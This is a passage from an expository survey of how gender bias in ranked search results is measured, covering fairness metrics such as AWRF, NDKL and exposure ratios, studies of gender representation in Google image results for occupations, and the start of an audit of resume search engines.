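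List comparison has weaknesses too. *Measuring Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (Ratz, 2023) found that word-based measures performed well only in some subject areas, but that list comparison was more affected by irrelevant results. The gendered queries may also find the wrong kind of page. For example, an article that assumes all executives are men has little reason to use the phrase "male CEO", so a search for that phrase could miss it.

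### Changing only the gender of a text

A controlled experiment avoids having to judge how gendered a page is. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 118 non-gendered queries in seven categories, such as career, child care and physical capabilities. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version, which makes 708 texts. The versions of a document differ only in words that indicate gender. For the query "how to become ceo", the male version of the relevant document is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?", and the other versions have "women" or "people" instead of "men".

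If a ranker consistently scores the male version higher than the female one, the difference must come from the gendered words. Comparisons with the neutral version are harder to interpret. An article about what enables women to become CEOs is narrower than one about people in general, so a ranker could reasonably place it lower for a general query. The neutral word may also match the query. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) reports this in some of the pairs with the largest score differences, such as one where "partner" matches the query "when is a partner too tall?"

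Krieg and colleagues describe the dataset as small, binary and Western in outlook. It also cannot show what people see when they search, since the real collection may contain many more texts about men than about women.

Abolghasemi and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole collection. They replaced each gendered word or name with a counterpart, such as "she" for "he", ran the same queries again, and measured how much the two top 10 lists overlapped. BM25's results were the least balanced but changed least after the swap, so a ranker can return unbalanced results even when gendered words have little effect on its rankings. However, the swap leaves words such as "nurse" unchanged. A neural ranking model, which scores results with a trained network, may have learned to associate that word with women, and this test would not detect the effect of that association.

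### Biases that cancel out

When signed measures are averaged across queries, male and female bias can cancel out. Suppose an engine returns only pages about men for ten career queries and only pages about women for ten childcare queries. Its average RaB and ARaB in the yes/no variant are zero, the same as for an engine with perfectly balanced pages. NFaiRR and TExFAIR are also zero for each of these queries, but on those measures zero is the least fair score, so their averages reveal the bias. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their averages do not account for how scores are distributed across queries. Reporting the average absolute bias, or separate results for each topic, would solve this.

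### The collection's own imbalance

Rekabsaz and Schedl adopted output bias from Kulshrestha and colleagues but did not subtract input bias. They argue that this does not affect comparisons between rankers that search the same collection. That is true of the difference between two scores, because subtracting the same amount from both would not change it. But a positive ARaB alone cannot show whether a ranker adds male bias or only reproduces the collection's bias. If the available pages have an average bias of 0.05, a ranker with an ARaB of 0.03 has reduced the male bias.

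The 2021 framework restores the comparison by calculating the FaiRR that a random order would achieve on average:

Expected FaiRR = average neutrality of the available pages × sum of the position weights

The published version of this formula has an extra factor equal to the cutoff. The five CEO pages have an average neutrality of 0.4, so random orderings of them would have an average FaiRR of 1.18. The actual order has a FaiRR of 1.03, slightly worse than chance.

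For the 215 sensitive queries, random selections from the whole MS MARCO collection would have an NFaiRR of 0.971, and random orders of BM25's top 200 passages would have 0.948. Every ranker that Rekabsaz and colleagues tested scored lower. This suggests that ranking adds imbalance, but a random order does not have to put useful answers first. Most passages count as neutral because they contain few or no gendered words, and many of the top 200 may not answer the query. If useful answers about governors or parents mention people more often than other passages do, a good ranker will score lower than a random order even if it favors neither gender.

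### A mention is not a stereotype

Word counts also don't measure what a page says about women or men. An article claiming that women lack the ambition to become CEOs contains many female words, so on these measures it would help balance a list of pages about male executives. Similarly, pages about men who work as nurses raise the male score, although they contradict a stereotype.

*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the query's topic. It uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. These are learned from large amounts of text and reflect associations such as the one between "nurse" and women. A high score should mean that queries about stereotypically female topics bring up documents about women, and likewise for men. To check this, the study compared the highest-scoring system with a perfect engine, which returns all the relevant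 documents and no others. For each query, it counted how many documents from each engine mentioned more men than women, or more women than men. A perfect engine is a better standard than a random order because it allows for any gender imbalance in the relevant documents themselves.

Grep-BiasIR allows a similar analysis, because two reviewers labelled the stereotype they would expect for each query, such as one about women for "how to easily clean at home". If a ranker favours the female version of a document for that query and the male version for "how to become ceo", the two preferences follow the stereotypes but would cancel out in a signed average. Neither method distinguishes pages that endorse a stereotype from pages that criticize it. Someone has to read the page to determine that, and Rekabsaz and colleagues leave for future research how their scores relate to the bias people perceive.

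## Do the measures agree with one another?

Measures that use different standards will disagree about some lists. A company choosing between two search systems can accept this as long as the measures agree on which system is fairer. Researchers test for that agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

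### Many measures on the same systems

Raj and Ekstrand wrote the main group measures in one notation and applied them to the same data. They used four book recommenders, with women authors as the protected group, and three academic search tasks from TREC, with 14, 23 and 5 competing systems. In the search tasks, the groups were based on the economic development of the authors' countries. Raj and Ekstrand had to leave out rND and related measures, which failed on missing labels and edge cases.

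In the common notation, nearly all the measures add up position weights by group, and they differ mainly in what they compare the totals with. Even so, they did not generally agree on which systems were fairest, and pairs that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. The most consistent pair was the expected exposure loss of Diaz and colleagues and AWRF with equal exposure as its target, which agreed to some degree in all four experiments and fairly strongly in three. AWRF agreed with the loss less consistently when its target was the makeup of the full dataset, so changing the target alone changed the order of the systems.

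*Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), the published version of the study, reports a different pair as the most consistent: AWRF and a score based on FA\*IR. Both are parity measures for single lists, so their agreement is less surprising. The change of pair suggests the exact pattern of agreement is fragile. The book data alone are weak evidence because four recommenders form only six pairs, compared with 253 in the task with 23 systems, and two random orders of four systems are identical one time in 24.

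Raj and Ekstrand also varied the design choices within each measure. Changing the probability that a reader stops after each result affected almost every measure. Switching to another type of browsing model strongly affected the expected exposure loss and the impact ratio, which compares clicks with relevance. The impact ratio was the most sensitive overall, and it is also the least robust because it can become infinite or undefined when a list contains no relevant results from one group. List length made no difference on the TREC data, but it affected the ratio measures and FA\*IR on the book data.

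A single formula can also rank methods differently when an analyst adjusts one setting. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) uses the generalized entropy index, an inequality measure with adjustable sensitivity, to compare methods for spreading exposure more evenly in recommender systems. Low settings emphasize providers who get too little exposure, and high settings emphasize concentration among those who get the most. On data from the game store Steam, the method FOCF did better than SDRO at low settings and worse at high ones. Two other methods also switched order. But for each of the two recommenders tested, one method had the lowest inequality at every setting.

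### Thirteen properties of a good measure

When measures disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, therefore listed 13 properties one might want from a group measure and checked 11 measures against them by proof and experiment. Most of the properties assume that everyone is equally relevant, so that relevance cannot justify a gap between groups. The table shows the results for five of the properties.

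| Measure | Shows which group loses | Bounded | Swaps near the top always count more | Same extreme scores at any list length | Same extreme scores for any group mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rND, rRD, rKL | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AWRF | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exposure difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exposure, treatment and impact ratios | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pairwise statistical parity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

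Pairwise statistical parity is the share of woman–man pairs in which the woman ranks higher minus the share in which the man does.

With the six applicants, AWRF is 0.98 whether the three men or the three women come first, so a reader can't tell from the score which group was ranked lower. The exposure ratio of women to men is 0.55 when the men come first and 1.82 when the women do. But with measures that ignore direction, such as AWRF, opposite biases can't cancel out when an analyst averages over queries, and a training procedure can simply push the score toward its best value.

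Ratios have no upper limit. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of women and men, and a search returns women in every place except the last. The exposure ratio is about 15 for a list of 10 and about 138 for a list of 100, so a few such queries could dominate an average. Ratios are also misleading when the process is fair. If a coin toss decides whether a woman or a man comes first in a list of two, the ratio is 1.58 or 0.63, and the average of 1.11 appears to favour women. Taking the logarithm of the ratio, as Raj and Ekstrand do, gives an average of zero. The exposure difference avoids both problems.

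For most measures, the score for the worst possible order depends on how many people are on the list, although it should not. If all the men rank above an equal number of women, the exposure ratio is 0.55 for 6 people, 0.60 for 60 and 0.72 for 600, because logarithmic weights fall more slowly further down the list. Pairwise statistical parity is −1 at all three lengths. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that scores from lists of different lengths are hardly comparable under the other ten measures.

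Changing the cutoff has a similar effect. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), a study of systems that predict connections in a network, varied the cutoff from 10 to 1,000. Unfairness, measured by NDKL and by a version of AWRF in which 0 is fair, fell quickly at first and then stayed near zero. The study presents this as a sign that its method is robust to the cutoff. But someone who looks at only ten results can learn little from a near-zero score at 1,000.

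A more serious problem arises when one group is a small minority. Suppose a list of 100 people includes five women, and the target is their 5% share of the list. AWRF is 0.999 with all five at the bottom and 0.98 with all five at the top, so putting the women last scores as fairer. This happens because their share of exposure can fall only from 5% to 3.6%, but can rise to 14%. Schumacher and colleagues found the same tendency in nearly all the measures they tested this way, and warn that it can hide discrimination against groups that already face it. *Measuring Group Advantage* (2021), an earlier comparison, also found that measures differ in how much unfairness they indicate, particularly when one group has a strong majority.

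AWRF can even change less after a swap near the top than after one further down. In an example from Schumacher and colleagues, two groups alternate in a list of six, and the first group has 57.1% of the exposure against a target of 56%. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 lowers its share to 55.0%, about as far from the target as before, so the score hardly changes. Swapping ranks 5 and 6 moves less exposure but brings the share to 56.2%, so the score changes more. This happens because AWRF measures distance to a target, and someone who considers both over- and under-representation unfair may not mind it.

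The measures that use relevance also depend on its scale. When Schumacher and colleagues added a constant to every relevance score for five TREC queries, the protected group went from having too much exposure to too little for two of the queries.

No measure has all 13 properties. Pairwise statistical parity has every property that applies to it except sensitivity to the top of the list, but it requires a ranking of the whole population, which is practical for a job with 50 applicants but not for a web search. Among the measures that also work on search results, the exposure difference does well. AWRF and the prefix measures satisfy only boundedness. Raj and Ekstrand still recommend AWRF for single lists because it meets practical needs that the 13 properties do not cover: it accepts several groups, uncertain group membership and any target.

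### Missing and mistaken labels

All these comparisons assume that the analyst knows each person's group, but real data often lack many of these labels. Analysts can leave unlabelled results out of the totals or treat "unknown" as an additional group. Leaving them out can change the verdict. If the gender of the top applicant of the six is missing, the women receive 50.9% of the remaining exposure, and the list looks fair. The women's true share is 35.5% if that applicant is a man and 65.8% if that applicant is a woman. Reporting both limits is safer. The original prefix measures handle missing labels even worse, because they start at rank 10 and rate any list with fewer than ten labelled results as perfectly fair.

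Missing relevance judgments affect the measures that compare exposure with relevance. Researchers usually count unjudged results as irrelevant, which Raj and Ekstrand call straightforward but biased. This approach understates the relevance of any group whose results the judges examined less often.

If labels are available but expensive, an analyst can buy a sample. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, choose results for labelling at random but favour those near the top, where most of the exposure is. They then correct for the uneven selection by dividing each labelled result's contribution by its chance of selection. A result with a 20% chance counts as five results, standing in for similar ones that nobody labelled:

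Estimated exposure of a group = Σ over its labelled results of w(rank) / chance of selection

They tested this on 800 simulated systems with labels for only 10% of the results. Ranking the systems by estimated exposure gave a tau of 0.83 with the true order, so about 9% of pairs were reversed. The simpler approach of deleting unlabelled results and moving the others up gave a tau of 0.56, with 22% of pairs reversed. Sampling that favoured the top results also did better than even sampling, which gave a tau of 0.71. For measures that only count group members in the top 30, the two kinds of sampling worked about equally well.

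The simulation used equal-sized groups and made group membership independent of relevance, so estimation may be harder on real data. Estimates of a group's share are right on average, but measures that take the absolute or squared gap between that share and a target can make sampling noise look like unfairness. Even a perfectly balanced list can appear unfair, because its estimated gap can be above zero but never below it. Kırnap and colleagues also assume that the labels they buy are correct.

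Gender labels guessed from names or photographs are often wrong. Suppose a program that infers gender from names mislabels 10% of women and 10% of men, regardless of rank. If women receive 35.5% of the exposure, their measured share is 38.4%, and if they receive 10%, it is 18%. These errors move every share toward one half, so an unfair list looks fairer when the target is equality. If the target is instead the pool's share of women, as labeled by the same program, the measured gap still shrinks by a fifth. Uneven errors can have the opposite effect. If the program mislabels 20% of women but only 5% of men, the 35.5% share is measured as 31.6%.

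An analyst who knows both error rates can calculate the true share, but the rates may vary between populations. The face-recognition errors in the dating-site audit, for example, varied with race. A program that outputs only "female" or "male" also mislabels every nonbinary person. Some measures, including AWRF and expected exposure, accept probabilities instead of definite labels. If 70% of people with a certain first name are women, a person with that name adds 0.7 of their exposure to the women's total and 0.3 to the men's. FA\*IR and the ratio measures need a definite label for each person.

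### Fairness and relevance in one number

Developers often want a single score by which to choose a system, so several measures combine fairness with relevance. TREC multiplies AWRF by nDCG. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022), in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness*, use a weighted average instead. Their fairness part compares the group mix with the target at every rank and weights each comparison by the probability that a reader finds a satisfying result there and stops:

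Fairness = Σ over k of P(reader stops at rank k) × [1 − divergence of the top k from the target]

Score = weight × relevance + (1 − weight) × fairness

The framework can average separate fairness terms for several attributes, such as gender and age. It also offers divergences for ordered groups. For example, if a scholarship ranking should favour the lowest income groups, including too many people from the second-highest of four groups is a smaller error than including too many from the highest, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two errors alike.

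Gao, Ge and Shah (2022), in *FAIR*, a measure unrelated to FA\*IR, reduce the value of each result according to how unbalanced the list is down to that point:

FAIR = (1/M) × Σ over i of value(i) / [1 + divergence of the top i from the target]

Here value(i) is what the result at rank i adds to an ordinary quality measure such as discounted cumulative gain, and M is that measure's highest possible total. One objection to older measures such as NDKL is that they divide the divergence by a position discount, so the same imbalance is penalized less lower down. A ranker can then improve its score by moving imbalance down the list. Rewarding this seems reasonable, since attention also falls with rank. FAIR is more distinctive in penalizing imbalance most where the results are most valuable.

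The table applies the three scores to the six applicants. The target is half the exposure for each gender. The weighted average gives its two parts equal weight, and relevance is the expected value of 1/k, where k is the rank at which the reader stops.

| Combined score | Men first | Alternating, a man on top |
|---|---|---|
| TREC product | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sakai and colleagues, equal weights | 0.79 | 0.82 |
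| Gao and colleagues, natural logarithms | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The alternating list scores better on all three measures, but the improvement is about 0.01 on one and 0.15 on another. A team weighing fairness against other goals would therefore make different decisions depending on which measure it used.

Systems with different strengths can also get the same combined score. The TREC score, which multiplies AWRF by nDCG, is 0.45 for a system with an AWRF of 0.90 and an nDCG of 0.50, and also for one with 0.75 and 0.60. Even when fairness and relevance have equal weight, one can affect the order of systems more than the other. Sakai and colleagues scored 21 systems that retrieve arguments on controversial questions, treating arguments for and against as the two groups. When they averaged fairness with a relevance measure suited to searches for one particular page, the combined order had a tau of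 0.89 with relevance and only 0.55 with fairness. With a relevance measure suited to broader searches, tau was 0.84 with relevance and 0.83 with fairness. One system ranked first on the narrower relevance measure, second on the broader one and eighth on fairness.

Their fairness part also depends on relevance, through the reader's stopping probability. If a list contains nothing relevant, the reader never stops satisfied, and fairness is zero even when the groups are perfectly balanced. This prevents useless lists from scoring well, but the number no longer measures fairness alone. Sakai and colleagues advise plotting fairness against relevance beside any combined ranking of systems. Rampisela measures a system's distance from the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither fairness nor relevance could improve without a loss in the other. Unlike fixed formulas, this distance accounts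 for what is achievable on a given dataset, but it is still one number, so fairness and relevance should also be reported separately.

### What to report with a fairness score

A score is hard to interpret without the measure's exact variant, its target, the position weights and the cutoff. Researchers should also explain how they obtained the group and relevance labels, how many were missing, and how they handled results without labels. Because scales differ so much, they should report the best and worst possible scores for the same candidates. They should also report each group's share of exposure, which shows which group was disadvantaged, and give a separate figure for relevance. To compare systems, they should add the number of queries and the margin of error, and say whether the order of the systems holds under other plausible weights and targets.

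For the six applicants, a short report might read: "With logarithmic weights over all six places, women received 35.5% of the exposure, against a target of 50%. The group's possible share runs from 35.5% to 64.5%. As the probability that readers continue to the next applicant rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the women's share rises from 11% to 42%. Women account for 49% of total relevance, as estimated from employers' judgments. All six applicants stated their own gender."

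## Gender bias in image search

Researchers can usually count the women and men in image results, whereas web pages can seldom be classified by gender. In 2013, women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO". How biased that is depends on the comparison. The figure would have been 27% if the results had matched the share of women among US chief executives at the time, and 50% if they had shown women and men equally. A third possible comparison is with the relevant images on the web, but their gender makeup is unknown.

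The first two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. The first three rows below come from a University of Washington account of the 2013 data, and the last comes from the Pew Research Center report *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018).

| Search | Women in images | Women in the job | Gap from workforce | Gap from equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 11% | 27% | −16 points | −39 points |
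| Author | 25% | 56% | −31 points | −25 points |
| Telemarketer | 64% | 50% | +14 points | +14 points |
| Plumber | 9% | 2% | +7 points | −41 points |

Parity measures require the same choice of target. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025), a study of professors' online visibility, argues for mirroring the world as it is. In their view, correcting for past inequality requires a picture of an ideal world, and cultures disagree about what that would be. But mirroring also requires choosing which group to mirror. Lam and colleagues compare their results with a workforce in which 28% of chief executives are women, and note that the figure for Fortune 500 companies is 4.8%, though someone who searches for "CEO" could mean either group.

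### Google's images of 45 occupations

The 2013 figures come from *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). The researchers started with the job titles in US labour statistics and removed those that were ambiguous, hard to turn into a search or usually gendered, such as "seamstress", which left 96. For each one, they downloaded Google's top 100 images in late July 2013, and three crowd workers labelled the people in every image.

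They then dropped occupations whose images were hard to label. Most pictures for "hairdresser" also showed a client, "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned many people with that surname. The remaining 45 occupations had a gender distribution similar to that of the full list of 535.

Kay and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the share of women in the images for an occupation from the share of women working in it. For an occupation with 50% women, they report about 45% women in the images, but their published coefficient gives 43.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. The average gap is small, and for nearly half of the occupations the two shares differed by no more than five percentage points.

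They also checked whether the images exaggerate stereotypes, making male-dominated jobs look even more male and female-dominated jobs even more female. A curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data somewhat better than one that didn't, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). Exaggeration and the general shortfall of women both reduce the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, while in female-dominated jobs the two effects roughly cancel out.

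A count of women and men does not show how the pictures portray them. Crowd workers rated the top images of each gender on eight adjectives. They rated people who matched the majority gender of a job as slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were models in sexualized costumes, so the difference in ratings may reflect worse pictures of the minority gender, the raters' own stereotypes or both.

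In another experiment, participants saw sets of eight images with different gender mixes, chose an image to illustrate the job in a business presentation, and rated the results. They tended to choose images that matched the job's majority gender, even after the analysis controlled for how professional or attractive the people looked, and they rated results higher when they fitted the stereotype. They had no general preference for images of men. If a search engine learns relevance from its users' choices, the preference for stereotypical images could affect its relevance scores, though Kay and colleagues did not test that.

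### Later counts

Lam and colleagues repeated the comparison in the summer of 2018 with 105 jobs and more than 10,000 images, using a program to label faces. Women were 46% of the workers in these jobs and 40% of the people in the images. The images under-represented women in 57% of the jobs and over-represented them in 42%. The ten largest shortfalls averaged 33 percentage points and another 50 averaged 12, so those ten jobs account for about a third of the total shortfall.

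Two later studies used other sets of occupations. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) estimated that women make up 42% of the people in images for an occupation whose workforce is half women, and found little improvement compared with the data of Kay and colleagues. It found a similar gap for race, with people of color making up 16% of the people in images for an occupation where they are 22% of the workforce. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) matched August 2020 images for 685 occupations with US labour data. It uses a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), which the table converts to percentages.

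| Study | Occupations | Women in the workforce | Women in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 45 | 50% (modelled) | about 45% |
| Lam and colleagues | 105 | 46% | 40% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | common occupations | 50% (modelled) | 42% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 685 | 46% | 42.5% |

The four studies used different occupations and labelling methods, but all found a shortfall of roughly four to eight points. This is good evidence that Google's images under-represented women relative to the US workforce between 2013 and 2020.

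The evidence that images exaggerate stereotypes is less consistent. Lam and colleagues found the opposite. At least 80% of workers are of one gender in 38% of the jobs they studied, but only 21% of the image searches were that lopsided. Women made up 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in images of plumbers, and 5% of machinists but 11% of the people in images of machinists.

Labelling errors could explain much of this. When Lam and colleagues checked their program against human labels, it mislabelled about 10% of men as women. At that rate, a page showing only male plumbers would appear to have 10% women. In the check, the number of women mislabelled as men nearly offset the number of men mislabelled as women, so the overall figure of 40% is more reliable than the figures for jobs with very few women. The program's figure of 10% for "chief executive" may be too high.

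Guilbeault and colleagues also compared images with text. They had people label the gender of faces in the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "neighbour" and "banker". For text, they measured how strongly each category's name is associated with words for women or men in a large collection of Google News articles. Images leaned male for 62% of categories and text for 56%. The average male lean was 0.14 in images, equivalent to 43% of faces being women, and 0.03 in text.

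Those two averages are in different units. An image score is a share of faces, whereas the text scores are rescaled so that the most gendered categories are at −1 and 1. Guilbeault and colleagues report that other ways of rescaling lead to the same conclusion. They also point out that part of the difference is inherent in the medium, because it is easier to mention a doctor in a sentence without giving a gender than to show one in a photograph without doing so.

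### What the order of the images adds

These percentages give the hundredth image the same weight as the first. Lam and colleagues also recorded the order in which the images appeared. Averaged over the 105 jobs, the first woman appeared at position 3.7 and the first man at 2.0. For "head cook", where women were slightly over-represented overall, the first woman was fifth. For "engineering technician", where women's share of the images was only 5 points below their share of the workforce, the first woman was eleventh.

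In 18 countries, image searches for "CEO" in the local language showed the first woman at position 16 on average, and the first man at about position 2. Women appeared before men in results for "housekeeper" and "customer service representative". Lam and colleagues did not have comparable employment data for every country, so they could not say whether the results under-represented women.

The late appearance of the first woman does not prove that the ranking pushes women down, because a group with fewer images will usually appear later even in a random order. If m of 100 images show women and each image shows one person, then:

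Expected position of the first woman in a random order = 101 / (m + 1)

In a random order of 40 women and 60 men, the first woman would appear at position 2.5 on average and the first man at 1.7. The gap widens when the number of women varies by job. If half of the searches return 20 women and the other half 60, the averages are 3.2 and 1.9, not far from the 3.7 and 2.0 that Lam and colleagues found. They also write that images of women tended to have a lower average position than images of men. This is stronger evidence that ranking has an effect, because both genders would have the same average position in a random order.

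To see how much the order can matter, suppose a search returns 100 images, 20 of them of women. The first ten all show men, as in the results for "engineering technician", and the 20 images of women are spread at random over the other 90 places.

| Measure | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Count of all 100 images | 20% |
| Exposure, logarithmic weights, 100 images | 17.4% |
| Exposure, reader continues with probability 0.9 | 7.7% |
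| Exposure, logarithmic weights, first 15 images | 5.0% |

If the 100 images were in random order, the expected figure would be 20% in every row. The last two rows are probably closer to what people see. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) cites eye-tracking studies in which people viewing image results in five columns looked mostly at the first three rows. The gender split across 100 images can therefore be close to that of the workforce even when the images people look at are almost all of men.

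A single search is weak evidence, however. If 20 of 100 images show women, a random order would fill the first ten places with men about one time in ten. An auditor checking searches for 105 jobs should expect several such cases by chance, and needs to compare women's exposure with their share of the images across all the searches.

Gleason and colleagues did weight images by position, using click rates measured at each rank. They collected 54,070 queries that US residents had typed into Google and Bing, rather than choosing queries themselves. Only 1,481 were open-ended queries about people, meaning they didn't name a particular person or specify a gender or race. More than 30% of these were about fashion. The researchers labelled the top 15 results on both engines for a sample of 220 queries.

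Women slightly outnumbered men on both engines, but the difference was within the margin of error. Sports had the lowest share of women (confidence interval 19% to 48%) and fashion had one of the highest (46% to 83%), but neither share differed reliably from the population's after correction for multiple comparisons. With at most 20 queries in each category, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. An overall balance can also hide too few women in sports results and too many in fashion results. The images skewed much more clearly toward lighter skin and younger people, and more than 80% showed someone who looked 40 or younger.

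### Searches for "person" and the images on the web

For some queries, the workforce and equality baselines are the same. About half of all people are women, so a search for "person" should show about half women under either baseline. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, ran this search on Google in local languages through servers in 37 countries, and ran it again three months later in 52. In Hungary and Turkey, about 90% of the images showed men. In Iceland and Finland the split was about even, and in Belgium about 70% showed women.

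Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index, tended to have more men in their image search results. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. The results also changed over time. The correlation between rounds was 0.60 for the 30 countries measured in both, so a figure for one country on one day is not very reliable.

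The Turkish-language web may simply contain more pictures of men, and the study does not rule out this explanation for its results. Kay and colleagues also leave open whether the gaps they found come from the web or from the ranking. Testing this would require knowing the gender mix of all the relevant images Google chooses from, which outsiders cannot see.

Guilbeault says in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the web has more images of men but ample images of both genders for every occupation in the study. If so, Google could meet either of the other two baselines without running out of images, which makes the web's makeup a weaker excuse for results that skew male. This does not show that Google's ranking adds bias, because an engine that sampled the web at random would also show more men.

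Gender bias also arises outside commercial search engines. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) tested two image search models, one trained on a specific dataset and the other on a vast range of web images and text. Both often returned gender-imbalanced images for queries that mentioned no gender.

### Rewording a repaired query

After the 2015 study attracted attention, the image results for "CEO" changed. *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (Feng and Shah, 2022) found that the proportions of women and men on Google were in line with employment statistics. But almost all the images for "CEO United States" showed men, as did all the images for "CEO UK". Bing showed the same pattern. Searches for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also returned different proportions of women.

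Feng and Shah then searched for ten occupations with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, collecting up to 200 images per search. They measured bias with a variant of NDKL that gives every prefix equal weight, using the workforce's gender mix as the target. Adding the country changed the gender mix of the images on all four engines, most clearly within the top 50. Shah calls repairing single queries a "whack-a-mole" approach, according to the University of Washington.

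The added words may also change what the searcher is asking for. "CEO" can bring up stock photographs of models in suits, while "CEO United States" may bring up more news pictures of people who run large companies, nearly all of whom are men. Some of the difference between the results could then reflect who actually holds these jobs. This explanation works less well for truck drivers or nurses, who are seldom famous, and it does not explain why the results for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" differ.

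Feng and Shah tested several ways to reorder the images for "CEO United States", whose original order had a bias of 0.172. Randomly swapping images lowered the bias to 0.144 on average at the strongest setting. FA\*IR with a target of one half lowered it to 0.084. A method that repeatedly moves up an image of whichever gender is furthest below its workforce share lowered it to 0.021. For "truck driver United States", where the original order was already close to the workforce's gender shares, random swapping increased the bias from 0.056 to 0.088.

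The most effective method requires a gender label for every image and a workforce figure for every query. Employment statistics have no such figure for "person" or most fashion searches, so a company that wanted to correct all its results would have to choose targets for those queries in some other way.

Gleason and colleagues collected the newest images in these studies in August 2022. The percentages describe Google between 2013 and 2022 and may no longer hold in late 2026, because search results change constantly.

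### What viewers believe afterwards

Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs. The estimates were fairly accurate, with the true shares explaining about 72% of the variation. Two weeks later, the participants saw image results with a manipulated gender mix and estimated again. The fitted equation, with every quantity as a proportion, was:

Second estimate = 0.07 + 0.07 × women's share of the images + 0.80 × first estimate

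Kay and colleagues describe this as a shift of about 7%, a figure later papers often repeat. The 7% is the weight of the images in the second estimate, so changing the results from all men to all women would raise the estimate by 7 percentage points. Raising the share of women in the images for "CEO" from 11% to 27% would raise it by about 1 point. The effect of one viewing is therefore small, and the experiment did not test whether repeated viewings add up.

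Images have more influence when people know little about a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans manipulated Google results for four obscure trades, including chandler and peruker (a wig maker). For each trade, either 90% or 50% of the people in the images were men. Beforehand, most participants thought a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time if they had seen the balanced images and 31% if they had seen mostly men.

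Participants then chose between a man and a woman for a job in that trade, based only on a photograph of each. They chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced images. A page of male perukers is reasonable evidence that most perukers are men, but not evidence of which of two applicants is better. Real employers also have resumes and interviews, so the effect on actual hiring is probably much smaller. In a further experiment, images with 70% women led participants to favour women.

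Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up occupations on Google itself and upload either an image or a text description of each, then rate how strongly they associated the occupation with women or men. Those who searched for images had stronger gender associations afterward than those who searched for text. Because the experiment compared images with text, it can't separate the effect of Google's choice of images from the effect of seeing people's gender at all. Images whose gender balance matched the workforce exactly might also have strengthened the associations.

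In the second study by Metaxa and colleagues, the share of women and people of color in the image results changed how interested participants were in an occupation and whether they expected to feel valued in it. The participants' own gender and race also made a difference. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognize biased results.

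These effects give each side of the baseline dispute an argument. If images influence what people believe about a job, results that match the workforce will tend to make those beliefs more accurate, and a page with equal numbers of female and male plumbers will make them less accurate. But if images also influence who feels welcome in a job, results that match the workforce may help keep the workforce as it is. Kay and colleagues expect that balanced results would seem worse to searchers at first, because searchers prefer images that fit the stereotype, but that this effect could fade as people got used to balanced results.

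## Gender bias in resume and talent search

A recruiter who searches a resume database gets a ranked list of people, and those far down the list may never hear about the job. Each result includes a job title, skills, education and experience, so an auditor can compare women and men who have similar listed qualifications, which isn't possible with image search.

### Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder

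In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma and colleagues searched three US hiring websites for 35 job titles in 20 cities. They collected up to 1,000 results per search, about 855,000 candidates in all, and used first names to estimate how likely each candidate was to be a man. They then tested for two kinds of unfairness.

Individual unfairness means that a woman ranks lower than a man whose resume has the same visible features. The test is a regression that predicts rank from those features and from gender:

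log₂(rank) = baseline for the list + Σ (effect × feature) + g × probability of being a man

The features include education, experience, the date of the last update, and how well the job title and skills match the query. A negative g means that men rank higher than similar women. Because the formula uses the base-2 logarithm of rank, being a man multiplies the rank number by 2^g. On CareerBuilder, g was −0.071 for the top 100 results, which multiplies the rank number by 0.952, a reduction of about 4.8%. If a woman is at rank 50, a man with the same features would be at about 47.6.

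As a check, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on matched candidates. They kept only women and men who shared a searched job title, a city and an education level. Experience and other features only had to fall into the same bands, because requiring identical values would have left less than 1% of the candidates. The table shows the results for the top 100.

| Site | Average rank, men / women | After matching | Men's advantage in the regression | After matching |
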